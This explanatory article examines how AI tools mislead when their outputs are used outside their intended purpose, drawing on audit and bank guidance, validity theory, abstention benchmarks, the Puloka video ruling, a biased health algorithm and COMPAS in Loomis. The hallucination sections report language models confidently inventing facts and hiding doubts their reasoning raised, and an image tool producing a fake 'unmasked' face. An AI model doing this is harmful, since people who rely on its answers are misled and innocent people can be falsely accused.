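# Plausible but Misleading AI Outputs: How Use Outside a Tool's Purpose Leads to Wrong Conclusions

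## What makes a credible AI output misleading?

An output from an artificial intelligence (AI) tool can be accurate and still mislead a reader who needed the answer to a different question. Police officers, doctors, lawyers, teachers and auditors all use tools that do one defined job, and people in each of these fields have read more into the results than the tools were designed to show. The mistake is easy to miss because nothing in the output looks wrong.

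*Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), from the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, gives the example of a tool that checks whether a set of contracts contains any leases and summarises the lease sections it finds. An auditor mistakes the result for a summary of the whole contracts, and so does not search them for anything else, such as an obligation for which the company might have to recognise a provision (a liability of uncertain timing or amount). The summary of the leases may be perfect, but if one contract also obliges the company to clean up a polluted site, the summary leaves that out because nobody set the tool to look for it.

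A tool's *intended purpose* is the task, users and conditions for which its makers designed and tested it, as stated by the maker or by the organisation that deploys it. *Off-purpose use* means relying on an output for a question, population or decision outside that purpose, without intent to deceive. It can happen when someone asks the tool a new question, or when they ask the usual question but treat the answer as if it addressed a different one. The lease auditor did the second, which does not show up in the tool's records.

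### Three risks, and where they blur

The FRC sorts the risks that AI tools pose to audit quality into three categories. *Deficient output* means that the output is wrong, incomplete or distorted. *Misuse of output* means that someone draws a wrong conclusion from an appropriate output. *Non-compliant methodology* means that the audit firm's methodology permits an approach that falls short of auditing standards, even when the tool works and staff follow their instructions. For example, a tool might examine every item in a population where auditors used to test a sample, but provide weaker evidence about each item than the traditional work would. If the firm's methodology overstates how persuasive such results are, auditors who follow it will be too confident in their conclusions.

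The guidance describes two forms of misuse. In *misinterpretation of output*, the auditor misreads the output's meaning, scope, limitations or certainty, as with the leases. In *misunderstanding of methodology*, the auditor may read the output correctly but misunderstand its role in the audit. In the FRC's example, the auditor treats a risk-assessment tool's output as the conclusion instead of using it to inform their judgement.

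The regulator does not quite keep to its own definitions. In the guidance, misuse involves an appropriate output. Yet the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet*, published the same month, illustrates misuse with a tool designed for one task that produces a plausible-looking output for another. That output may well not be appropriate. The guidance itself warns that tools may produce deficient outputs or fail to work outside their *use cases*, where a use case is one defined task in one setting, for which a firm can test and approve a tool.

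Another example in the FRC's guidance is also hard to classify. A user prompts a tool to assess a company's internal controls one at a time and then add up the results. The prompt does not mention weaknesses that several controls share, so the total may make the company's controls look stronger than they are. The FRC classifies this as deficient output, although the tool followed the prompt exactly.

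The passages are consistent if "appropriate" and "deficient" describe how well an output answers a particular question. The rating of each control may be right even though the total is a poor evaluation of the controls as a system. Similarly, the lease summary is complete as a summary of leases but badly incomplete as a summary of contracts. The FRC's categories therefore separate cleanly only after someone has decided which question the output should answer. This matters in practice because a firm can reduce deficient outputs by testing the tool on its task, but no amount of testing on leases would have warned the auditor who thought the task was something else.

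### Validity belongs to a use

Educational testers faced this problem long before auditors did, when they had to work out what an exam score justifies concluding. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick argued that validity is a property of what the scores mean, including any action that meaning implies, and not of the test itself. On this view, whether the meaning holds for other groups or settings remains an empirical question. If a mathematics test places pupils well in next year's courses, that success is not evidence that the same scores can show which pupils should repeat a year, still less which teachers are good at their jobs. Messick used "score" broadly, for any summary of observed regularities in people, objects or institutions, so the argument is not limited to exams.

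Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turned the idea into a procedure. Anyone who wants to rely on a score writes out the argument from the score to the claim, including every inference and assumption, and then asks how plausible each one is. Ambitious claims need more support than modest ones, but they also tend to be more useful, which partly explains why people make them. Kane adds that evidence for an interpretation does not validate a use built on it. Rejecting a use does not necessarily discredit the interpretation either, so the lease summary is still a good lease summary despite the auditor's mistake. In this tradition, *validation* means gathering evidence that an output supports a particular conclusion in a particular use.

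Some measurement theorists disagree with parts of this. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that the word "validity" now covers two incompatible concerns, the support for what a score means and the support for how people use it. A rival account places validity in the instrument or its results, for example in a causal link between the thing measured and the measurement. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, regard that account as complementary to Kane's because it concerns what validity is, while Kane's concerns how anyone could know that an inference is sound. Neither objection justifies the lease auditor's inference. On any of these theories, a tool that responds reliably to leases is a good instrument for leases, but its output is not evidence about clean-up costs.

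Freiesleben and Zezulka apply the argument to machine learning, where researchers compare models by their scores on shared test sets called benchmarks. They write the general form as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M, together with assumptions A, supports an inference I. One of their cases is the Fragile Families Challenge, in which researchers used models to predict how young people's lives would turn out. All the models did poorly, and some researchers asked whether life outcomes are unpredictable in principle. The low scores alone cannot settle that question, because they would look much the same if the sample were too small or the data lacked the features that matter. The inference needs further evidence to rule those explanations out.

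The same framework explains why a tool's accuracy figure does not travel. Testers run a model f on examples with known answers and average its errors. They treat the average as an estimate of the *expected error*, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where X is a future input, Y the correct answer to it, and ℓ the penalty for getting it wrong. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the estimate is sound if

- the test examples are independent of the model, so that its makers did not, for instance, train it on them;
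- the examples are independent draws from one and the same population;
- there are enough of them.

Weaker versions of these conditions are sometimes enough, but X and Y are fixed throughout. Applying the tool to a different population changes X, and using it to answer a different question changes Y. In both cases, the published figure estimates a quantity that doesn't interest the new user. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating generative AI, makes a similar point about measurements of such systems. Evidence that a measuring instrument is valid in one context may not hold in another, so anyone who moves it to a new context has to examine it again.

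### From output to decision

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, sets out Kane's argument as a chain from a performance to a score, then to similar tasks, to the real domain, and finally to a decision. For an AI output in someone's daily work, a shorter chain from output to interpretation to conclusion to decision is enough. Each step rests on an assumption, as it does in the lease example.

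| Stage | What happens in the lease example | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The tool summarises the lease clauses | The tool found every lease clause and summarised it faithfully |
| Output to interpretation | The auditor reads a summary of the contracts | The summary covers everything the auditor thinks it covers |
| Interpretation to conclusion | The auditor infers that no contract calls for a provision | Whatever is missing from the summary is missing from the contracts |
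| Conclusion to decision | The auditor carries out no further procedures | The conclusion is firm enough to act on, and the firm's method allows the output to settle the matter |

Only the top row concerns the tool's performance. The auditor's inferences from the second row onwards are reasonable. If the document really were a thorough summary of the contracts, the absence of provisions from it would be decent evidence that the contracts contained none. The auditor's only mistake is a false belief about scope, and the wrong conclusion follows from it.

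Misunderstanding of methodology belongs in the bottom row. An auditor may correctly understand that a risk-assessment tool rates an area of the accounts as low risk, and go wrong only by stopping there. Non-compliant methodology also belongs in that row, but in that case the firm made the mistake when it wrote the rules.

### The same warning in bank supervision

US bank supervisors drew a very similar distinction fifteen years before the FRC did. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, generally known as SR 11-7. It traced the risk of relying on a quantitative model to errors in the model and to incorrect or inappropriate use by a bank. Even a fundamentally sound model with accurate outputs could carry high risk if a bank misapplied it. The supervisors judged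 the accuracy of outputs against the model's design objective and intended business uses, a reference point that the FRC's term "deficient" leaves unspecified.

The 2011 text also describes how a model can end up being used outside its purpose without any misreading. A bank may deliberately apply an existing model to a new product or market, but it may also inadvertently use a model outside the environment it was designed for, as market conditions or customer behaviour change. In the second case, the bank uses the same model to answer the same question as before, but the population has changed.

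On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the sentence about sound models almost word for word and adds that using a model beyond its intended purpose brings additional uncertainty and risk. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and banks will not face supervisory criticism just for departing from it, although the agencies can still act against unlawful or unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

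The revised guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content in response to instructions, and agentic AI, which works through several steps towards a goal with some autonomy. The agencies describe these technologies as novel and rapidly evolving, and expect each bank to determine suitable controls through its own risk management. Other AI models remain in scope. It is therefore wrong to cite SR 11-7 today as the rule for a bank's chatbot, because the agencies have withdrawn it and its replacement excludes chatbots. One can easily argue that the principle should still apply to them, but it is not a supervisory expectation.

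### Invented facts, abuse and ordinary error

Other failures can lead to the same wrong decision. Many tools like the lease tool run on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in reply to instructions. An LLM may report a lease clause that appears in none of the contracts. The FRC lists such invented facts, or "hallucinations", among deficient outputs, together with omissions, distortions, faulty reasoning and inconsistencies. If the tool reports a ten-year lease as a one-year lease, it has made an ordinary error. An auditor who knows that the summary covers only leases, but files it as a full contract review to save a week's work, is deliberately abusing the tool. The FRC's term "misuse" covers honest mistakes, which the everyday sense of the word usually does not.

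A reviewer who compares the summary with the lease contracts will catch an invented clause or a wrong term. But the comparison won't reveal a mistake if the summary is accurate and the auditor draws an unsupported conclusion from it. To catch that mistake, the reviewer has to check whether a list of lease clauses is enough evidence for what the auditor concluded.

One event can fall under several of these headings. For example, when someone uses a tool outside its intended purpose, it may start to produce made-up information, and the person may also misread the output.

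### When a new use is legitimate

People often find good uses for a tool that its makers did not foresee, and the objection to such a use no longer applies once someone has validated it. The Federal Reserve asks banks that extend a model beyond its original application to consider further analysis of the new use and its limits, and to review their existing controls. The FRC treats a firm's certification as covering a tool in a particular use case, and lists a materially different use case among the reasons to certify again.

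Freiesleben and Zezulka's four-step procedure for validating an inference, adapted from educational testing, can easily be applied to the lease tool. Suppose a firm also wants the tool to screen contracts for provisions.

1. The firm defines the inference it intends to draw: if the tool flags nothing, the contract contains no obligation that calls for a provision.
2. It specifies the conditions that would make the inference valid. The tool's instructions must cover the relevant kinds of obligation, for example, and the test contracts must resemble those of the firm's clients.
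3. It gathers evidence for and against those conditions, perhaps by running the tool on contracts that specialists have already reviewed.
4. It constrains the inference to fit the evidence. If the tool keeps missing clean-up obligations in construction contracts, the firm excludes construction contracts or drops the claim about clean-up, and then goes through the steps again.

The result may be a narrower use than the firm hoped for, but it is a use with evidence behind it.

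Often nobody takes these steps because nobody notices the new use. *Function creep* is the gradual spread of a tool or its data to purposes its makers did not build it for. Koops observes in *The Concept of Function Creep* that hundreds of publications a year use the term as a criticism, but few explain why a given expansion should be called function creep rather than "innovation". Part of the answer is whether anyone has validated the tool for the new use, at least when people treat its outputs as evidence. If audit teams find the lease summaries handy and gradually stop reading the contracts, the firm is relying on the summaries for contract review, a use it never chose or tested.

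## Why does a tool answer a question it was not built for?

A new use can spread unnoticed partly because the tool seldom blocks it. Many AI systems return a well-formed answer for any input. Classifiers, image software and language models do so for different reasons, and the available remedies all prevent some useful answers as well.

### Classifiers without a "none of these"

Suppose an audit firm uses a classifier to sort documents into leases, loans and insurance policies. For each document the model computes one score per class, which can be any number, positive or negative. A formula called *softmax* then converts the scores into probabilities. If zᵢ is the score for class i, its probability is

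pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

where exp(z) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power z, and the sum runs over all the classes. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to one. Scores of 4, 1 and 0 become about 94%, 5% and 2%:

| Class | Score | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lease | 4 | 54.60 | 93.6% |
| Loan | 1 | 2.72 | 4.7% |
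| Insurance policy | 0 | 1.00 | 1.7% |
| Total | | 58.32 | 100% |

Someone then submits an employment contract, which belongs to none of the three classes. Its regular payments and notice period might still resemble a lease closely enough to produce the same three scores. The formula always divides 100% among the three classes, so the screen shows "lease, 94%". That figure is the model's estimate of the chance that the document is a lease, assuming it belongs to one of the three classes. A user with no reason to consider that assumption will read it as the chance that the document is a lease at all.

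Softmax also discards the overall level of the scores. Scores of −6, −9 and −10 give the same percentages as 4, 1 and 0, because subtracting 10 from every score divides every exponential by the same number, which cancels. A document that matches all three classes badly can therefore also get 94% for one of them.

Designers can add a fourth class for everything else, but the model learns that class from the examples they collected and may still misclassify a kind of document they did not think of. Face searches have a related weakness, since software that ranks the closest faces can return candidates even if the right person is not in the database.

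### Detail that the camera never recorded

When software makes a photograph four times as wide and four times as tall, it replaces each original pixel with a block of 16. If the original pixel recorded the average brightness of that patch of the scene, the software has one known average and 16 unknown values. If the average is 100, all 16 pixels could be 100, or eight could be 50 and eight 150. The second case allows 12,870 arrangements, including a sharp edge and a speckled pattern. Neighbouring pixels make some arrangements more likely than others, but they don't determine which one matches the scene.

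*When AI Invents the Pixels*, Resch's article for defence lawyers, contrasts two ways of adding pixels to an image. Conventional resizing computes the new pixels from the recorded ones by a fixed formula, for example by copying the nearest pixel. The result may look blocky or soft, but another analyst can reproduce it. Generative software instead fills in detail typical of its training images. Resch cites a 2024 study from NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, which proved that uncertainty about the true scene grows as restored images look more realistic, and that perfect realism at least doubles the uncertainty inherent in the restoration problem.

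A court faced this problem in *State of Washington v. Puloka*, a triple-murder case. A bystander had filmed about ten seconds of blurred video of the shooting on a phone. The defence offered a version that a videographer had sharpened with Topaz Video AI, a commercial editing tool. The state's expert, a certified forensic video analyst, testified that the process had raised the number of pixels roughly 16-fold, so about 15 in every 16 pixels would have come from the algorithm. The analyst also testified that the tool had removed information from the original. The videographer did not know which videos the makers had trained the tool on, or whether it used generative AI.

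The judge excluded the enhanced video in March 2024. The defence had to show that the relevant scientific community generally accepted the method, according to *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The judge identified that community as forensic video analysts, who had not peer-reviewed or accepted the method and could not reproduce its results. Resch quotes the judge's objection that the tool "uses opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown". The trial went ahead with the original video, and the jury convicted Puloka in May 2024.

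By choosing which community's opinion counted, the court also decided which purpose the tool had to serve. Video producers use such tools to make attractive pictures, so their satisfaction is good evidence that the tools do that, but not that the added detail matches the scene. The ruling comes from a single trial court and does not bind other courts, although Resch found no published US decision that had approved generative enhancement as trial evidence.

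Outside court, people can use AI to enhance images without a judge's approval. In January 2026, a masked agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) reports that users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to "unmask" the agent in a still from an eyewitness video. A picture of a bare-faced man, apparently generated by Grok, then began to circulate as the agent's face. When a mask covers part of a face, the image gives software no data about the covered part. Hany Farid, a digital image analysis expert at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that AI enhancement can produce a clear image that has no value for identifying anyone.

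The picture spread with a name, Steve Grove. At least two men with that name faced public anger, though neither had anything to do with the shooting. One owned a gun shop in Missouri and the other published the *Minnesota Star Tribune*. The shop owner told PolitiFact that Meta had removed his personal Facebook account and quickly denied his appeal. NPR could not establish where the name came from, so the picture may not have led anyone to either man. But people did mistake an invented face for a real one, and news organisations later identified the agent as someone else.

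### Why language models guess

A language model faces no such mathematical obstacle, because it can produce "I don't know" as easily as any other text. But the usual ways of training and scoring models discourage *abstention*, which means refusing to answer when a question is out of scope or the evidence is too weak.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, traces the problem through two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to produce text that resembles a huge body of existing text. Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has seen little about a person cannot tell the right date from a plausible wrong one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will make up answers for at least 20% of birthdays after this stage. The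 researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

The second stage, post-training, could in principle teach the model to abstain. But developers want high scores on benchmarks, and most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Any guess with a chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, though an abstention might still score lower under its guide than an answer with invented facts.

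They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score of a guess is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 90% makes a wrong answer cost nine points. At 75% the cost is three (the paper prints two, but that doesn't follow from its formula).

Developers often train a model on the preferences of human raters, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. As a result, the model can earn more reward for a plausible made-up answer than for an honest "I don't know".

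### Tests of abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Meta, tested whether 20 models would decline to answer more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some questions rest on a false premise or have no known answer, and others leave out something essential. For example, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The researchers made more questions of this kind by deleting the background information from ordinary maths and science problems, leaving only the final question. Another language model judged whether each response counted as an abstention, and agreed with human labels 88% of the time on a sample.

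The main measure was *recall*, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. It ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on a medical dataset. Larger models did hardly any better than small ones. Models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning did 24% worse on average than the models they were built from, and often made up the missing information. Their reasoning often included doubts that their final answers left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that the internal states of such models reflected whether a problem was solvable even when their answers did not.

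The drop fits Kalai and colleagues' account, because reasoning training typically rewards correct final answers. Kirichenko and colleagues also followed one family of models through successive stages of training and found that abstention fell at the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer work suggests that this behavior is fairly easy to change. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the improvement described in its title. According to *AbstentionOPSD* (2026), a single training example is enough to change when a reasoning model abstains. This suggests that developers can fix a model fairly easily, but also that a routine update could undo the fix, so a firm that tested last year's version would have to test again.

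Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests current models in a different way, by measuring factual recall. Unlike most benchmarks, it penalises wrong guesses (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The current version has 3,000 questions. The net score is in effect the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstaining does not lower the score. The *hallucination rate* is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions.

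In late 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest net score, 67, and answered 79% of questions correctly. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, so about 12% of its answers were wrong and about 9% were partial answers or abstentions. When the model did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did so just 4% of the time, a measure called the hallucination rate. A model's score can improve while its hallucination rate gets worse. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 scored seven points higher on the benchmark than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when uncertain.

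Neither number is enough to choose a tool by. The net score is equivalent to the rule Kalai and colleagues proposed with t set at 50%, so any guess with better than even odds raises the expected score. Few auditors or doctors would accept that threshold. A model can also get a low hallucination rate by refusing often. One that declined every question would score 0%, and the third-lowest rate on the list, 8%, belongs to a very small model, LFM3-1.7B. Still, scoring has moved in the direction proposed in the OpenAI paper. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on these questions 10% of the firm's overall index and avoiding hallucination another 5%.

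These tests measure whether a model holds back when it lacks a good answer. But a model can correctly answer some questions that are outside a tool's purpose, so a model with perfect scores on every benchmark above might still answer them.

### Remedies and their cost in coverage

Engineers can add checks around a model, but these somewhat reduce *coverage*, the share of legitimate requests that the tool answers. One check, which could be used with the document classifier, tests for unfamiliar inputs.

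1. The engineers collect documents that represent the intended use, and keep some of them out of training.
2. They choose a measure of unfamiliarity. The highest raw score is a simple one, since it distinguishes a 4 from a −6 where softmax does not. Another is the distance between a new document and the training documents, after the model has converted each of them into a list of numbers.
3. They compute the measure for the documents they kept back, and set a cut-off that 95% of those documents pass.
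4. The system sends anything beyond the cut-off to a person.

That cut-off is set to reject one legitimate document in 20. If the firm handles 10,000 leases, loans and policies a year, staff will have to sort about 500 of them by hand. These will mostly be unusual documents, for which staff might have most wanted the tool's help. A looser cut-off would reduce this work but let through more documents of types the tool wasn't built to sort. The employment contract with scores of 4, 1 and 0 would pass the raw-score test anyway, because its scores resemble those of an ordinary lease.

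A confidence threshold screens a tool's answers instead of its inputs. Engineers first check that the tool is *calibrated*, which means, for example, that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. They then set a confidence level below which the tool doesn't answer. Suppose a tool answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. With a threshold, it answers only 700 and gets 679 right, so the error rate among its answers falls from 10% to 3%. The threshold has stopped 79 wrong answers and withheld 221 right ones. It is worth using if a wrong answer does more than about 2.8 times as much harm as a right answer does good (221 divided by 79), which is likely in a hospital and less so in a search for old emails.

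Calibration, like accuracy, holds only for the kind of input engineers tested. Off-purpose use often involves other kinds, so the misread employment contract, with a confidence score of 94%, passes a 90% threshold. For language models, Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the threshold in the prompt and comparing accuracy and error rates at different thresholds. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt, or standing instructions, describing when a model should abstain. With it, models abstained more often when they should have, but not much more often on questions they should have answered. The researchers doubted that it fixed the underlying problem.

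Neither check covers a familiar-looking question that the model answers confidently and correctly but that the product should not answer. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) discusses an assistant built into clinical research software. The assistant is meant to answer questions about the software's configuration and documentation, but a user might ask it for a diagnosis. Even a correct reply could breach regulations or professional norms.

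Zhou's method starts from the declared scope of the product. Testers write prompts that deliberately go outside that scope, such as requests for treatment advice, and define the acceptable response to each, which may be a refusal, a safe redirection or an alternative within policy. They use automated checks to find refusals and forbidden content, though Zhou rates automation as highly suitable for spotting refusals but less so for subtler content. They test the filters separately and then the whole product, and repeat the tests whenever the model, its instructions or the documents behind it change. They also add new prompts as people find ways around the old ones. Zhou developed the framework from experience with one such product.

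Such a test can make a product look safe when it is only unhelpful. A filter that blocks the word "diagnosis" would pass the test on every prompt about patients' symptoms, but it would also turn away a researcher asking how to add a diagnosis field to a form. The test set therefore needs legitimate questions that resemble forbidden ones. Abstention researchers take a similar precaution. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) used 8,220 prompts from AbstentionBench, 44.7% of them unanswerable, so a model that always abstained would have failed on more than half.

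### When the question is in scope and the conclusion is not

All these checks use only what the user submits and what the system produces. Suppose two auditors give the lease tool the same contracts and the same prompt. One wants to know about the leases, and the other mistakes the result for a summary of the whole contracts. The documents are familiar, the request is in scope and the summary is correct. The checks give the same result for both auditors, so they either let the second one through or block the first, whose use the firm has approved. A more accurate detector would not help, because nothing in the data distinguishes the two.

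Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model replies about mobile phones. Nobody could spot the mistake from the prompt and response alone, and the paper's definition of an error excludes such cases.

Software could catch the second auditor's mistake only if it had a record of why that auditor wanted the summary. A firm might, for example, require staff to enter their reason. A scope filter could then flag "to check for provisions", but it might well accept "contract review", since reading the leases is part of reviewing the contracts.

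## When is a score read as measuring something else?

An attentive auditor might notice the lease summary's limits because it mentions leases, but a score gives fewer clues. "High risk" or "98% AI-generated" can look like the answer to almost any question about a patient, a defendant or an essay. A reader can be wrong about what the score predicts, which decisions it can support, or which people it works for.

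### Health costs as health needs

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to choose whom to enrol. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one widely used example. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

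The researchers obtained the scores, insurance claims and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified automatically for the programme, and doctors considered those above the 55th for enrolment. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores, even though the algorithm did not use race.

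This happened because the algorithm's makers had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. It did this about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including trouble getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors. Cost was a *proxy*, a quantity measured or predicted in place of the one that matters. Care for someone who is ill but can't get to a clinic costs little, so an algorithm that predicts costs scores them as if they were healthy.

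The study's best-known result is that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure comes from a simulation, not from a better algorithm. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In a separate experiment, they trained new models to predict different quantities and looked at the top 3% of patients in each ranking:

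| Quantity predicted | Share of Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of costs therefore nearly doubled the share. This result is a better guide than the 46.5% to what a hospital could expect from a new model, because the new model had to predict patients' health, whereas the 46.5% relied on looking it up afterwards.

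Doctors corrected only a little of the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each score band. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2%.

The hospital used the algorithm for its stated purpose of identifying complex health needs, so this was not off-purpose use in the ordinary sense. Predicting cost also made some sense, since sicker patients generally cost more and the programme was partly meant to save money. But checking only the stated purpose would not have revealed the problem. The hospital also needed to check what the model predicted. When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it reproduced the result on its own data from 3.7 million patients. Together they tried an index that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess illness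 among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

### Expected outcomes and deserved ones

A prediction of what an institution will decide can also be mistaken for a judgement about what it should decide. US patients whose insurer refuses to pay for treatment can often appeal to an independent reviewer. In *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus*, Gartner (2025) trained models to predict, from a short description of the case, whether the reviewer would overturn the refusal. The most accurate model was right in 74% of test cases.

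Gartner explicitly rules out reading these predictions as appropriate outcomes. The models learned from past decisions, which may contain biases that nobody can fully correct for. The data also cover only the refusals that patients appealed. A prediction that a refusal will stand means that the case resembles ones patients usually lost, but those patients may have deserved to win.

The forecast can still help a patient decide whether an appeal is worth the trouble, although Gartner warns that a wrong forecast could persuade someone to give up necessary care. It would be much less suitable for the reviewer, because if reviewers began to follow the predictions, they would repeat their predecessors' mistakes and the model would appear to become more accurate. As in the hospital study, the remedy starts with changing what the model predicts. Gartner suggests building a different model to predict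 whether an appeal *merits* success, with new labels based on law and policy.

### A corrections tool at sentencing

The company Northpointe, now called equivant, designed the COMPAS tool to help corrections departments place offenders, supervise them and plan their treatment. It uses an offender's criminal file and an interview to score three risks from one to ten: misconduct before trial, any new offence and a new violent offence. Wisconsin's corrections department adopted it statewide in 2012, and the scores began to appear in the reports judges read before sentencing.

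The leading case is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The presentence report showed high risk on all three scales, but warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison. The judge still cited the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, in ruling out probation. Loomis received two consecutive sentences totaling 11 years, six of them in confinement.

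Loomis argued that using COMPAS scores in sentencing violated his right to due process, because the scoring method was secret, the scores described groups rather than individuals, and the tool took gender into account. The court upheld the sentence. The trial judge had explained that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the justices found that the scores had carried little or no weight.

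They did restrict how judges may use the scores in future. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The scores may help a judge assess whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community, but they cannot be the determinative factor. The court also required any presentence report with a COMPAS assessment to warn judges that

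- the company has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it calculates the scores;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin;
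- its developers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The last warning matters because courts sentence people to punish them for past crimes and to deter other people, as well as to prevent new offences. A forecast of reoffending is relevant to prevention, but it doesn't measure how much punishment a past crime deserves. The court therefore called COMPAS a poor fit for setting the length of a sentence.

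The limits are hard to apply, though. If a judge considers the score and concludes that someone cannot live safely in the community, the usual alternative is prison. Chief Justice Roggensack tried to clarify the limits in a concurrence, writing that a court may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it for the sentence. A judge can easily write this distinction into a judgment, but it is hard to check whether the judge followed it, because giving the score any weight means relying on it to some extent.

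### Does a group score say anything about one person?

Loomis's expert witness compared COMPAS to car insurance, where companies estimate risks for groups of drivers. Northpointe's own guide for practitioners also described risk assessment as predicting the behaviour of groups. The corrections department gave the example of an unemployed young person with an early first arrest and a history of failing under supervision, who will get a medium or high score for violence even with no violent offence on record.

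Some psychologists went further and argued that group data make such scores almost meaningless for individuals. In 2007, Hart and colleagues examined a different tool for predicting violence. For one of its risk bands, they calculated a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 44% for the group's risk, but 3% to 91% for an individual's. Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, showed that the second interval was a mistake. Hart and colleagues had used a formula for the share of a sample that reoffends and set the sample size to one, but kept the whole group's figure of 35%. In a sample of one, that share can only be 0% or 100%.

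Imrey and Dawid also explain why a better formula could not have fixed the calculation. Suppose that 60% of a large group reoffends. Perhaps every member had a 60% risk, or perhaps 60% were certain to reoffend and the others never would. If researchers pick two members at random, the probability that both reoffend is 36% in either case (0.6 × 0.6). With only one outcome per person, the data look the same in both cases. Researchers could tell the two cases apart only by observing each person repeatedly, which is not feasible for the offences that courts worry about. The group's rate is still the average risk of its members, which can be useful to know.

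A judge who decides from experience, without a score, that a defendant is dangerous is also generalising from other people, usually without keeping a record of how often such forecasts came true. Judges can take account of facts that a tool ignores, such as a recent serious injury. The corrections department expected its staff to disagree with the scores in about 10% of cases for reasons of this kind. But the judge still has to guess how much the injury matters from what happened to others. The objection that scores are based on groups is therefore a weak reason to prefer intuition. The objection that a score is being used outside its purpose is stronger, because it would apply even to a perfect forecast.

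### What counts as "high" depends on the decision

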